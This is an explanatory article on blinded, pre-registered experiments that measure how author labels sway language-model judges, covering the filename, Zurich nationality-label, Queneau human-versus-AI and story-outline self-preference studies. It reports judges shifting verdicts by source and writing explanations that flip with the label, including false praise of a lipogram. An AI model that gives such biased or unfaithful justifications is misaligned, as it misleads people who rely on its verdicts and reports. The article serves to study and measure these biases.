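# Blinded and pre-registered comparisons of language-model judgements

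## What is compared, what is hidden and what is fixed in advance

People ask large language models to mark essays, review research papers, rank answers and decide which of two arguments is better. Researchers call a model in this role a judge. A judge's verdict ought to depend on the text alone, but it can also depend on who appears to have written it. To measure this effect, researchers borrow methods from medicine and psychology. They hide or swap the author's name, compare verdicts on identical texts, and write down their predictions and planned analysis before they collect data.

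In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) sent Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 a 340-word exam answer that he had written himself and asked it to rate the quality of the writing with one number from 0 to 10. He made the request 152 times under each of two filenames, keeping the text identical. The marks averaged 3.56 with the filename "Document.md" and 4.25 with "Document_from_Claude.md". The standard deviations were 0.22 and 0.42 respectively, so the standard error of the difference between the averages is about 0.04.

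The gap is real, but it depends on how the answer is submitted. Popov had sent the filename and text together in one message through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. When he ran the same test from within Claude, the two averages were 5.57 and 5.58. When he uploaded the answer as a file, the gap reversed, with averages of 4.77 under the neutral name and 4.49 under Claude's.

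Other experiments also gave mixed results. In a demonstration in *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), ChatGPT gave a third-grade essay a higher score when the prompt described the pupil as "White" than when it said "Black", though this was tested on only one essay. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found no such effect in reviews of research manuscripts, where one judge's scores averaged 7.43 with the authors hidden, 7.44 with prestigious authors and 7.38 with obscure ones. Anyone who relies on a judge therefore has to measure the effect for that judge, that type of text and that way of presenting the text.

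### The parts of a comparison

A session is one run of a judge that starts with an empty context. Each of Popov's 152 repetitions was a separate session. A label is a statement of authorship given to the judge with the text, and it may be true or false. "Document_from_Claude.md" is a false label because Popov wrote the answer. In the blind condition, the judge receives no statement of authorship, so Popov used a neutral filename.

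Names also appear inside texts, in bylines, affiliations and acknowledgements. Redaction means removing or replacing them. Popov removed identifying details from his four documents and saved them as plain text, because richer file formats carry hidden information about their origin. He acknowledges that redaction is limited, because a model's favourite words and cadence are much harder to remove than its name, and some judges can recognise their own writing without a label.

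A control version of the material differs from the tested one in a single known respect, so a difference in verdict has only one likely cause. In a second experiment, Popov added the filename ending "_v2", which names nobody. If marks changed as much under "_v2" as under "_from_Claude", the presence of an ending would explain the change just as well as the author's name.

Labels can easily differ in more ways than the experimenter intended. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) asked people and models to compare passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that tells one trivial anecdote in ninety-nine styles, with imitations by the model GPT-4. The task was to choose the passage that better matched a given style. One label read "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and the other "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". Besides contrasting a human with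 a machine, these labels contrast a famous author with a product and "written" with "generated". Haverals and Martin therefore ran the model judges again with only the labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored". The preference for the human label stayed about as large, which is much better evidence than the first run that authorship itself caused the preference.

### Three kinds of blindness

Medicine has used blinding since the eighteenth century. In 1784 a French royal commission that included Benjamin Franklin examined animal magnetism, an invisible fluid that healers claimed to direct into their patients. *Animal Magnetism*, an 1837 review, reprints long extracts from the commission's report. One woman felt heat wherever the magnetiser pointed his fingers. But when the commissioners blindfolded her and she was magnetised on the stomach and back, she felt heat in her head and pain in her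 eyes and left ear. They then took the magnetiser away and let her believe he was still at work, and she felt the same heat and pains. This last trial tested the effect of her belief without the treatment, much as putting a false author's name on a text tests the effect of the name on a judge.

Modern trials involve many more people, each of whom may or may not be blinded. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a guideline for reporting medical trials, advises against using the phrase "double blind" on its own. It cites a survey of 200 trials described that way, which found that investigators had blinded 18 different combinations of people. About one trial in five had not blinded the participants, the carers or the data collectors. The guideline asks trialists to state whether each group was blinded, and a study of language-model judges should do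 the same for three roles.

Blinding can mean that the judge does not know who wrote the text. This is what most people mean by the term, and the blind condition, together with redaction, is meant to achieve it.

A person who scores free-text verdicts should not know which condition each verdict came from. Judges often write comments as well as numbers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), for example, asked for two or three sentences of justification with every set of scores. Someone who rates such comments for harshness, and knows which ones followed the label "another language model", may find the harshness they expect. The condition should be removed from the file, and any mention of the supposed author should be redacted from the comments. Hopewell and colleagues warn that if one letter stands for a whole condition, a single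 slip unmasks every item in it. It is therefore better to give each verdict its own random code.

The analyst can also be kept from knowing which group is which. Hopewell and colleagues note that an analyst who knows can, often unintentionally, choose the more favourable outcome or time point, or exclude certain patients from the analysis. In a study of language-model judges, the analyst could similarly drop replies as "malformed" or choose between two reasonable averages. The analyst needs to know which scores belong together, so the scores need group codes, but these can be "group P" and "group Q" until the calculations are final.

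How much blinding matters depends on the kind of verdict. Evidence from medicine is mixed, and Hopewell and colleagues consider blinding most important where the outcome is subjective. Popov's judges returned only a number, which a program can read, so there was no free text to interpret and blinding a scorer would have added nothing.

### The label effect

Write Y(text, label) for a judge's average score on one text under one label, taken over repeated sessions, and Y(text, no label) for its average on the same text in the blind condition. Then:

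label effect = mean over texts of [ Y(text, label) − Y(text, no label) ]

Suppose a judge scores three essays out of 10, in separate sessions, with and without the label "written by Claude". The scores are made up.

| Essay | No label | "Written by Claude" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 6.6 | +0.6 |
| B | 7.2 | 7.0 | −0.2 |
| C | 4.5 | 5.3 | +0.8 |

The label effect is (0.6 − 0.2 + 0.8) / 3 = +0.4 points. Essay C is the weakest of the three, but this doesn't distort the result because each subtraction compares an essay with itself. The label raised essay A's score by 0.6, but an experimenter who compared A with the label to essay B without it would get 6.6 − 7.2 = −0.6 and wrongly conclude that the label lowers scores, because B is the better essay.

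Each Y has to be an average because a judge does not give the same mark every time. Popov found that 95% of Sonnet's single marks fell between 0.52 below and 0.72 above the average for the same document and filename. With only one session per cell, a difference of 0.4 could easily arise by chance.

Blind scores also show the direction of a label's effect. If a judge gives 7 under one label and 6 under another, the first label may have raised the score or the second may have lowered it, and a blind score can show which. Haverals and Martin's figures illustrate this with choices instead of scores. Their thirteen models chose the GPT-4 passage 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with true labels and 64.1% with the labels swapped. The gap of 34.3 percentage points between true and swapped labels therefore consists of a drop of about 20 points under the true labels and a rise of about 15 under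 the swapped ones. The 556 human participants' choices shifted in the same directions but less far, from 55.3% without labels to 47.8% with true labels and 61.5% with swapped labels.

The mean hides variation between texts. An average of +0.4 doesn't show that essay B's score fell. Real data can vary in the same way. Popov compared the filenames "from_Chen" and "from_Sergey" with Google's Gemini 4 Argon as the judge and found an average difference of only −0.05. However, the name Chen gained 0.24 points on the exam answer and lost 0.35 on an extract from a popular book. Reporting only the average would have suggested that the name barely affected this judge's scores.

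### Fixing the plan before the data exist

When results vary between texts, an experimenter can also choose which ones to report. Popov had predicted that each judge would score a document higher under its own family's name than under a rival's. Sonnet favoured Claude's name over its rivals' on only one of the four documents, an exam answer, by 0.75 points. It favoured the rivals' names by 0.56 points on a book extract and by 0.49 on an article about junior chess. The average over all four documents was −0.10, against the prediction. Anyone free to report only the exam answer could have claimed that Sonnet was biased towards its own maker.

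Pre-registration removes that freedom, or at least makes its use visible. It is a dated statement of the hypotheses, materials, exclusions and analysis, fixed before the data exist. Popov registered his plan on AsPredicted, a website that stores such plans, with the average over all four documents as the test. He rightly presents the breakdown by document as exploratory, a pattern worth testing on new texts, and he then tested it on ninety.

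In medicine, pre-registration takes the form of trial registration, and under the CONSORT checklist every trial report should give the registry, registration number and date. Behavioural scientists had their own reasons to adopt the practice. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) describes the case of Brian Wansink, whose laboratory at Cornell published well-known findings on eating, such as that larger plates make people overeat. Investigators found that the laboratory had often p-hacked, slicing and reanalysing its data until something reached statistical significance, and journals retracted eighteen of its papers. The term comes from the p-value, the usual measure of how surprising a result would be if there were no effect. With enough ways to run an analysis, one will look significant by chance.

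A committed record is a file of predictions or plans fixed before the sessions in a way that makes later changes detectable. The usual tools are a hash, which is a short string computed from a file that changes if any character of the file changes, and git, a program that keeps every saved version of a file with its date. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) is a study of how to shrink models, not of judges, but it provides an example. Before collecting any pilot data, the researchers saved a file in git with their hypothesis, the control baselines, a numerical range for the predicted effect, and the results that would make them shelve the idea. They call the timestamp "a record, not a gate", since it cannot stop anyone from planning a bad experiment. Git also takes its dates from the user's own computer, so an outsider has good reason to trust them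 only if a third party received the file at the time.

### How models differ from human participants

A person who has marked an essay under one name will recognise it under another. Haverals and Martin therefore assigned each human participant to only one of their three conditions, and did not mention AI in the blind condition. A language model keeps no memory between sessions, so the same model can judge every version of a text in separate sessions, and each text serves as its own comparison. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), four models each rated 4,800 statements under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings.

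The advantage holds only if the sessions are empty. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, points out that chat websites may add remembered facts or a user's standing instructions to each conversation. He recommends sending requests through the model's programming interface and checking that no software in between returns a stored answer to a repeated question. He also warns against counting sessions as if they were people. Running a thousand sessions with one judge measures that judge precisely but gives no information about other judges.

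Models also infer a lot from small cues. In Lin's example, if a prompt prices a product at $8 instead of $5, a model may infer that the whole market has shifted. Similarly, the label "Written by a pupil" changes the supposed author but may also change the standard that the judge applies, and only control versions can separate the two effects.

Popov's first study collected 10,944 marks from three judges for about 36 dollars. At that price, a researcher can privately try prompts until one gives the wanted result, then register that prompt. Thomas and colleagues argue that ordinary pre-registration therefore protects much less here than it does in a human study. Pre-registration relies on the data not existing yet, but anyone can generate data from a released model at any time. They propose registering the study for a model that has not yet been released.

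A judge may also have been trained on the text, in which case removing the author's name does not blind the judge. For this reason, Popov used documents that had never been online. Queneau's book appeared in 1947 and is famous, so some of Haverals and Martin's judges may well have been able to identify who wrote the passages, regardless of the labels.

The model behind a name can change without notice, so a difference between blind scores collected on Monday and labelled scores collected on Friday may come from a change in the model rather than the label. Lin advises researchers to record the exact model version and the date of every session. Mixing the conditions in random order, as Popov did, also helps, because a change in the middle of a run then affects them all alike.

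## Changing only the named author: the Zurich source experiment

Commentators often say that language models share the politics of the countries and companies they come from. DeepSeek's Chinese models have a reputation for being pro-Chinese, and Elon Musk has called OpenAI's "woke". Germani and Spitale, of the University of Zurich, thought there was little evidence for such claims, so they had four models judge thousands of statements on political and social questions. They also varied the named author of each statement, which produced the more surprising result.

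### How the 192,000 ratings arise

The same four models wrote and judged the statements: OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 from Musk's company xAI, and Mistral Large from the French company Mistral. These versions date from November 2024 to January 2025, so they are much older than the judges in Popov's study.

Germani and Spitale chose 24 topics in eight groups of three. The groups included pandemic policy, healthcare, the environment and human rights. The group on politics and international relations contained Taiwan's sovereignty, the war in Ukraine and the war in Gaza. They asked each of four models for one concise paragraph giving its opinion of the right position on each topic, and made each request 50 times, which produced 4,800 statements.

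Every judge then rated every statement under ten conditions. One condition named no author. Four named a human, described either as "a person" or as a person from France, China or the US. One named an unspecified language model, and the last four each named one of the models in the study and its country, as in "Deepseek Reasoner, a LLM from China". These conditions produced the 192,000 ratings, 20 of which Germani and Spitale discarded because the replies were malformed.

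The prompt asked the judge to rate its agreement with the statement from 0 to 1 and to explain the rating briefly. A judge could think a statement well argued and still disagree with it, so a low rating here doesn't mean the same as a low mark for an essay. Each judge rated each statement only once per condition. The average over a topic's 200 statements is fairly steady, but a change in the rating of a single statement could be partly due to chance.

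The four human labels serve as controls for one another. If ratings fall under "a person from China", the cause might be the mention of a human author or of any nationality. Comparing the label with "a person" tests the first explanation, and comparing it with the French and American labels tests the second. The labels for named models have no such controls, because each changes the kind of author, the product and the country together. For example, Grok 2 gave political statements lower ratings under DeepSeek's name, but the experiment can't show whether the product or its association with China caused the drop.

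### Agreement without a name

In the blind condition, the average rating was above 90% for every pairing of judge and writer, and usually closer to 95%. Mistral and o3-mini rated their own statements only slightly higher than other models' statements. A Chinese model, a French model and two American ones therefore mostly endorsed each other's positions. Germani and Spitale conclude that talk of "AI nationalism" is premature.

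I would be more convinced if the judges had also rated the opposite positions.

A judge that accepts any moderate, well-phrased paragraph would also produce ratings near 95%. A control version of each statement, rewritten to argue the reverse, would have exposed such a judge. Four models that shared one political slant would also agree with each other. The title of UZH's news article, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, therefore goes further than the data support, even with its qualification "Until Source Is Revealed".

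The blind condition is still essential to the experiment, as the ratings on Taiwan's sovereignty show. With no author named, DeepSeek gave its own statements an average of 92% and Grok 2's only 56%. If Germani and Spitale had always shown the true author, readers could easily have mistaken this gap for bias against an American rival. The blind ratings show that DeepSeek rated Grok 2's statements lower because of their content.

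The same reasoning supports Germani and Spitale's main claim that naming a source creates disagreement. The judges' ratings were close together without names and moved apart once names appeared. If every condition had named a source, the spread between judges might have looked like the national ideologies they were looking for.

### The fall under a Chinese author

All four judges agreed less with statements attributed to "a person from China" than with the same statements attributed to "a person". The effect was strongest in DeepSeek, the only Chinese model. Its average agreement over all topics was 6.18 percentage points lower than in the blind condition.

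On politics and international relations, ratings fell further from the blind condition for DeepSeek (24.43 points) and Grok 2 (14.22) than for Mistral (4.51) and o3-mini (2.64). Only Mistral's fall was not statistically significant, although it was larger than o3-mini's. The test that Germani and Spitale describe for such comparisons treats the two sets of ratings as if they came from different statements, so it does not use the design's main strength, which is that each statement is compared with itself.

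The effect is more concentrated than these averages show. The political topics make up one eighth of the statements but account for about half of DeepSeek's overall fall. Within that group, DeepSeek's ratings fell by 23.19 points on Ukraine and rose by 1.17 on Gaza. If the group's three topics count equally, ratings on Taiwan must have fallen by about 51 points. UZH mentions a reduction of "up to 75 percent" on topics such as Taiwan, but this is a maximum rather than a typical effect.

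One of Grok 2's statements was in favour of recognising Taiwan as a sovereign state. DeepSeek rated its agreement at 85% when the author was given as "a person" and at 0% when the author was given as "a person from China". Its explanation for the 0% rating was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. DeepSeek's rating of a statement in favour of a free press similarly dropped from 95% to 20%. A drop also occurred with an American author. Grok 2 rated its agreement with a statement supporting universal public healthcare at 95% under "a person" and 0% under "a person from the USA", and its explanation was that the statement did not fit the American system.

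Germani and Spitale argue that the judges infer what a person from a given country is likely to think and then measure the statement against that view. Their results fit this explanation better than a general dislike of Chinese authors, which would lower ratings on every topic. They found no visible effect on environmental topics, and on Gaza both DeepSeek and Mistral agreed slightly more with Chinese authors and slightly less with American ones. They also suggest that developers may have trained the models to follow official positions on sensitive subjects. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, but a further test could add the author's opinion to the label, as in "a person from China who supports Taiwan's independence". If ratings fall because the statement doesn't match the expected opinion, this label should remove much of the fall.

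Newer models may behave differently, but the available evidence doesn't settle this. In Popov's first study, a document scored about 0.05 points out of 10 lower under the name "Chen" than under "Sergey" when Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon was the judge, and there was no measurable difference with GPT-6.1 Sol. However, Popov's labels gave a name but no country, and he asked about writing quality in documents on subjects such as junior chess in Wales. The political opinions a judge might expect from the author could hardly matter there, so the small effects don't show that newer judges would treat the Taiwan statements fairly.

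### Human and AI labels on the same story

Three of the four Zurich judges also agreed slightly less with a statement when it was attributed to an unspecified language model. Compared with the blind condition, Mistral's ratings fell by 0.85 points, DeepSeek's by 0.53 and Grok 2's by 0.34. These effects are much smaller than the fall on Taiwan, but they concern agreement with a position, and an AI label might matter more in judgements of taste.

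*Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI* (Haverals and Martin, 2025), a preprint of the Queneau experiment described earlier, reports that swapping the labels moved the models' choices by 34.3 percentage points and human readers' by 13.7, in both cases towards the passage labelled as human. All thirteen models' choices shifted in this direction, and even those of the least affected, Llama 4 Maverick, shifted more than the human readers' did on average.

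Plainer labels had made little difference to this preference. Haverals and Martin also tried to give the machine an advantage by using the labels "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human", but the models still favoured the human label by a similar margin. This makes it hard to attribute the result to Queneau's fame.

Something about GPT-4's writing may also have made the labels unusually persuasive. In a second study, fourteen models each wrote versions of the thirty exercises, and each then judged the versions by all fourteen. The models chose the AI passage 54.5% of the time without labels, 39.9% with true labels and 65.7% with swapped ones. The 25.8-point shift between true and swapped labels is smaller than in the first study, but it no longer depends on one model's prose.

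In *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors*, Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora (2026) found a similar preference in Italian. They asked four models to assess three short stories that ChatGPT had written in the manner of Roald Dahl, and collected 3,600 questionnaires. The models rated a story higher when the label named a human, or a human working with an AI, than when it named an AI alone. Three stories are a small sample, and without a blind condition the experiment can't show whether the AI label lowered the ratings or the human labels raised them.

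The models in Haverals and Martin's experiment had to explain their choices, and their reasons often changed with the label. In the Cockney exercise, Barbara Wright's translation of Queneau respells words heavily to imitate the accent, while GPT-4's version relies mostly on slang such as "geezer". With true labels, the models chose GPT-4's version in only 9 of 39 runs, and Mistral Medium 3 dismissed it as "standard English with occasional slang". When the labels were swapped, so that GPT-4's version was credited to a human, the models chose it in 35 of 39 runs, and Mistral Medium 3 praised its light use of dialect as "more natural and less forced".

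A lipogram avoids a particular letter, in this case "e", so anyone can check which version follows the rule. Wright's does, but GPT-4's contains nine instances of the letter. The models nevertheless chose GPT-4's version more often when the labels were swapped, in 23 of 36 runs compared with 11 of 38 with true labels. GPT-4o Mini wrongly praised that version for leaving the letter out. Human readers chose it less often when the labels were swapped, 6 of 33 compared with 12 of 31, but with groups this small the difference could be chance.

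Labels mattered less in an exercise called "Feminine", where the models chose Wright's version far more often whatever the labels were. GPT-4's version received 1 of 39 choices in the blind condition, 4 with true labels and 7 with swapped labels.

The reversals in the reasons are weaker evidence than the choices. A judge that switches to the other passage has to write different reasons, so some reversal would occur even if the label had no separate effect on the reasoning. Haverals and Martin also leave open whether the explanations reflect what caused the choices. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, showed judges pairs of summaries with no labels and with swapped labels, and compared the explanations only in cases where the verdict stayed the same. Any shift towards the label in those explanations can't result from a changed verdict.

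### Placebo labels and the code-review design

Comparing one author label with the blind condition can't show whether a judge favours that kind of author, because naming any author may change its ratings. In Germani and Spitale's results, o3-mini's ratings rose from the blind condition by 0.60 points when the named author was a language model and by 0.67 points when it was "a person". Someone who had tested only the language-model label would have concluded that o3-mini favours other AI systems, although naming either kind of author had almost the same effect.

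A placebo label helps to catch this mistake. It names an author the judge can know nothing about, such as an invented model, so any effect it has can't come from the author's reputation. Tapwal and colleagues used a credible badge that carried no information about the summaries as a placebo, and report that judges adjusted their verdicts and explanations to placebo labels as well as to real ones. But a judge may take such a badge as a recommendation, so an unfamiliar name makes a better placebo.

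Code review allows more controls, because tests can show whether a program contains a known bug. Suppose a judge reads short programs, some with one planted bug, and must either accept each program or send it for testing. The code stays the same and only the tag naming the submitter changes. The figures below are made up.

| Submitter tag | Programs accepted without testing |
|---|---|
| No tag | 20% |
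| Invented model | 27% |
| "An external assistant" | 26% |
| Real model released after the judge's training data end | 28% |
| Well-known rival model | 38% |
| The judge's own name | 38% |

The condition with no tag is the baseline that shows the direction of each effect. Here the rival's name raises acceptance by 18 points.

The comparison with an invented model rules out the explanation that any name would have had the same effect. The invented name raises acceptance by 7 points, so the remaining 11 points depend on the particular rival. Several invented names are better than one, because a single name may happen to resemble a real product. Using several also shows how much acceptance varies between meaningless names, and a real name's effect should be clearly larger than that variation.

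The generic-assistant tag names no brand. If the judge were more likely to accept code simply because an AI wrote it, this tag would raise acceptance about as much as the rival's name does. The word "external" could itself suggest that the code is less trustworthy, so the tag needs careful wording.

Invented names may look artificial, which could affect the judge's response. Names of real models released after the judge's training data end avoid this problem because they look like ordinary product names, and the judge can't have read about how well those models perform. The judge may still rate a new version of a familiar product by the old version's reputation, so the experimenter should ask it, in separate sessions, which names it recognises and who makes each model.

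Naming the judge as the author tests whether it favours itself. In the table, the judge's own name and the rival's have the same effect, so a general trust in well-known models is enough to explain the result. If the experimenter had tested only the judge's own name, the 18-point rise would have looked like self-preference. Chae and colleagues tested a stronger cue than a name, using labels that state outright that the judge wrote the text.

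Finally, the experimenter can put the tag before the code, after it or in a full sentence. If the tag has an effect only when it comes first, its position is part of the cause, and the result shouldn't be generalised to other ways of presenting the code. Popov's filename effect reversed when he uploaded the file, which shows that presentation can matter in practice. If the tag has no effect in any position, the experimenter should also ask the judge to name the person who submitted the code, to check that it processed the tag.

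### When the source is evidence

These controls can establish that a verdict depends on the submitter's name. They can't establish that the judge is wrong to use it.

Suppose testing a program takes 5 minutes and a bug that gets through takes 100 minutes to repair. Accepting the program without testing then saves time on average if the chance of a bug is below 5%. If 2% of one submitter's past programs had bugs and 10% of another's did, a judge who knows nothing else should accept code from the first and test code from the second. If the second submitter's program looks clean, and this halves the odds of a bug, the chance of a bug falls only to about 5.3%. The judge should still test it, even if it would accept the identical program from the first submitter. Once the program has passed tests that catch every bug, the submitter's name gives no further information about whether it has one.

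Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, proposed that a model should change its answer more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one. Most of the 299 American users in a pre-registered survey agreed. The researchers then asked thirteen models questions with numerical answers, told each model that a particular news site had given a different answer, and measured how far the model's answer moved. The models made larger changes for the more reliable site only about half the time, close to chance, and the site's popularity influenced them roughly twice as much as its reliability.

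So a judge can use the wrong feature of a source, and it can also give the right feature the wrong weight. The correct weight is sometimes calculable. Imagine a question with four possible answers and a source that is right with probability r. If its errors are spread evenly over the three wrong answers, it names any particular wrong answer with probability (1 − r)/3. Its support for the answer it names, compared with any one alternative, is therefore

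r ÷ [(1 − r)/3] = 3r/(1 − r).

For a source that is right 70% of the time, this ratio is 7, so its suggestion should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by seven. For a source that is right 25% of the time, the ratio is 1 and the suggestion should change nothing. Below 25%, the suggestion should count against the answer. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) used the logarithm of this ratio as a benchmark for two models, Qwen and Gemma, while varying the stated accuracy of a source from 0% to 100%. Both models moved towards the suggested answer even when the stated accuracy was 25% or lower, which is an error because a source described that way is no better than guessing.

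Models can also give too little weight to a source's record. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), three Qwen models could identify which of two sources had the better record almost every time, yet swapping the records changed their final choices by no more than 4 percentage points. A small label effect therefore does not show that a model judges well when the source matters.

The formula assumes that errors are evenly spread. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies this as one of the conditions under which a rational judge needs to know only a source's reliability. If a source regularly makes one particular arithmetic slip, its support for the answer that slip produces is much weaker evidence than its overall accuracy suggests. The danger is greatest when the judge tends to make the same slip.

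A label effect is an error when the source has no bearing on the question. For example, a judge doesn't need to know who wrote a lipogram to check whether it contains the letter "e", and a filename doesn't affect the quality of the prose in the file. Placebo labels are useful partly because an invented name has no record that could justify trusting one submitter more than another. A famous researcher's name is a harder case because it may reflect a real record of careful work.

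A judge should sometimes ignore a source even when it is informative. Pupils from one school may write better essays on average, but an examiner who adds marks for the school is no longer marking the essay alone. Some exam boards hide candidates' names so that examiners judge each script on its own merits, and a language model marking scripts should do the same.

By these standards the fall under Chinese attribution looks mostly like an error. An author's expertise could matter on the few Zurich topics that involve facts, such as the origin of COVID-19, but "a person from China" is almost no evidence of expertise. Nationality also doesn't make an argument for Taiwan's sovereignty better or worse. DeepSeek's explanation was that a Chinese author would be unlikely to hold such a view. That is a reason to doubt the label or to think the author unusual, but not to reject the statement. If anything,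 people who argue against their own government's position deserve slightly more credence, because they have less to gain.

DeepSeek may instead have rated how well the statement fitted its supposed author. The rating would then be reasonable, but it would not answer the question asked. Whichever explanation is right, a user who saw only the 0% could not tell that the author's nationality had produced it. UZH recommends asking a model the same question twice, with and without the source, which would at least reveal the difference and let the user decide whether the source deserved that much weight.

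## Ten models judging story outlines with and without authorship labels

A model acting as a judge may give its own work high marks because it is biased or because the work is good. Chen, Wang and colleagues point out in *Beyond the Surface* that the gap between its marks for its own work and its marks for others' work doesn't show which explanation is right. The problem is harder with prose, because each model has its own style and may like it.

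Chae and colleagues, at KAIST in South Korea, removed style from the comparison by having the judges score lists of ready-made sentences, none of them written by the models. The judges first scored the lists blind, then scored some of them again after being told that each was their own or another model's. These labels were correct half the time.

### Outlines without prose

The sentences come from a library of 200 story constraints that Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) compiled in *Style over Story*. Each constraint is one sentence describing a feature a story should have. There are 50 each for events, style, characters and setting. All are 15 to 20 words long and share a grammatical form, so a model has little reason to pick one for its wording.

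Ten models each chose 20 constraints as the most useful for writing a single story. Five were commercial models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and five were open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model repeated the task 30 times, which produced 300 lists. Each list works as a bare story outline, although nobody wrote the stories.

The models' choices of constraints still often helped identify them. Two random outlines would share about 2 of their 20 constraints, but two of GPT-5.5's typically shared about 11. Chae and colleagues also built a simple classifier that compared each outline with the other 299, found the five most similar and guessed the model from those. It was right for 152 of the 300 outlines, or 50.7%, against 10% by chance. It identified all 30 outlines by GPT-5.5 and all 30 by Llama 4 Maverick, but only 3 of the 30 by Mistral Large 3.

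A judge has a much harder task than the classifier because it gets one outline in an empty session, with no labelled examples for comparison. Chae and colleagues suspect that the traces are too faint for a judge to recognise its own choices, but they don't report testing this by asking judges to guess who wrote an outline.

### The blind scores

Each of the ten models judged all 300 outlines three times without labels, which took 9,000 sessions. The models gave marks from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, "dimensionality" (how far the elements depend on one another) and "tellability" (whether the story has a point worth telling). The 20 constraints and the four criteria appeared in shuffled order in each session. The main outcome is the average of the four marks.

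| Judge | Own outlines | Others' outlines | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.88 | 3.79 | +1.09 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.78 | 4.92 | +0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.86 | 4.34 | +0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.01 | 3.50 | +0.51 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.73 | 4.49 | +0.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.41 | 4.21 | +0.21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.51 | 5.47 | +0.04 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5.94 | 6.02 | −0.08 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3.68 | 4.35 | −0.67 |
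| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3.75 | 4.65 | −0.90 |

Seven of the ten judges gave their own outlines higher marks on average. The gap was statistically significant for Kimi, GPT-5.5 and Claude. It was also significant for Grok and the smaller Qwen model, which gave their own outlines lower marks. But nearly every judge placed Kimi's outlines among the best, so Kimi's high marks for its own outlines may have been deserved.

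To allow for this, Chae and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates an overall effect together with separate adjustments for groups of related scores:

score = β₀ + β_S · is_self + (1 | judge) + (1 | selector) + (1 | selection_id)

The first term, β₀, is the typical score for an outline that another model wrote. The variable is_self equals 1 if the judge wrote the outline and 0 if it didn't, so β_S is the number of extra points a judge gives its own outlines.

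The other three terms are the adjustments, which statisticians call random effects. The first is for each judge's severity, and the second is for the general quality of the outlines from each selector, the model that chose the constraints. The third is for each of the 300 outlines, because an outline's 30 scores, three from each of ten judges, are not independent evidence. The statistical model treats the adjustments as following a bell curve and pulls extreme values towards the middle.

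Suppose the average score is 4.5, a judge usually marks 0.5 points below average, and its own outlines are 0.8 points better than average. The predicted score for its own outlines is then 4.5 − 0.5 + 0.8 = 4.8. If the judge gives them 5.0, the extra 0.2 counts as self-preference.

With all ten judges, β_S was +0.181 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.23). The plain average of the ten gaps in the table is 0.182, so adjusting for severity and quality hardly changed the result. It couldn't have changed it much, because every judge scored every model's outlines equally often. A severe judge therefore lowers the "own" and "others" averages by the same amount, and a model that makes good outlines raises both equally. The adjustments can explain why Kimi has a large gap, but not why the average gap is above zero.

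### Two judges that barely vary their scores

The average gap disappeared when Chae and colleagues left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, with β_S falling to +0.003 (interval −0.05 to 0.06). On every criterion, these judges had given one of two neighbouring marks at least 81% of the time.

The two judges' outlines explain this result, even though neither judge had much of a gap and leaving both out raises the plain average gap from 0.18 to 0.23. The published figures imply that the other eight judges marked Llama's and Mistral's outlines about one point lower than everyone else's. The regression therefore predicted that Llama and Mistral would mark these outlines low too, and it treated the difference between those predictions and their usual high marks as self-preference. But a judge that gives almost every outline a 6 will do the same for its own weak outlines, even if it has no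 self-preference.

The exclusion is therefore reasonable, but it decides the result and appears to have come after the scores. Chae and colleagues mention no pre-registration and no exclusion rule fixed in advance. The 81% figure seems to describe what these two judges did, because anyone choosing a threshold beforehand would more likely have chosen 80%. A reader can't tell how many other rules Chae and colleagues might have considered. Saving a rule such as "exclude any judge that gives more than 80% of its marks as two neighbouring numbers" before the first session would have removed the doubt.

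Chae and colleagues also ran a check that keeps all ten judges. Their first regression assumes that every judge favours itself by the same amount. The second adds a random slope, which lets that amount vary between judges. The average is still +0.181, but the interval now runs from −0.08 to 0.44 and the p-value is 0.173. The estimated standard deviation between judges is 0.41 points, more than twice the average.

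This result is weaker evidence against self-preference than the +0.003 makes it seem, because the data are compatible with an average self-preference of almost half a point as well as with none. More sessions would barely narrow the interval, since most of the uncertainty comes from having only ten judges that differ so much. Halving the interval would take about forty judges.

Judges' biases in opposite directions can also average out to near zero. In his second study, Popov estimated blind self-preference separately for three newer judges, using ninety model-written texts. GPT-6.1 Sol favoured its own family's texts by 0.34 points out of 10 and Gemini 4 Argon favoured its own family's by 0.55, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 marked its own family's down by 0.28. These texts were ordinary prose, and researchers still dispute what causes self-preference in prose, so the figures may not carry over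 to outlines.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, offer a regression that deals with the flat judges directly. In simplified form, it is:

judge's score = severity + sensitivity × human score + self-preference + family preference

In the regression, each judge has its own sensitivity, which measures how much its marks rise when people think an answer is better. A judge that gives everything a 6 has a sensitivity near zero, so the regression doesn't predict lower marks for its own weak work, and its uniform marks aren't counted as self-preference. Chae and colleagues could have used this method to keep all ten judges without having to defend an exclusion.

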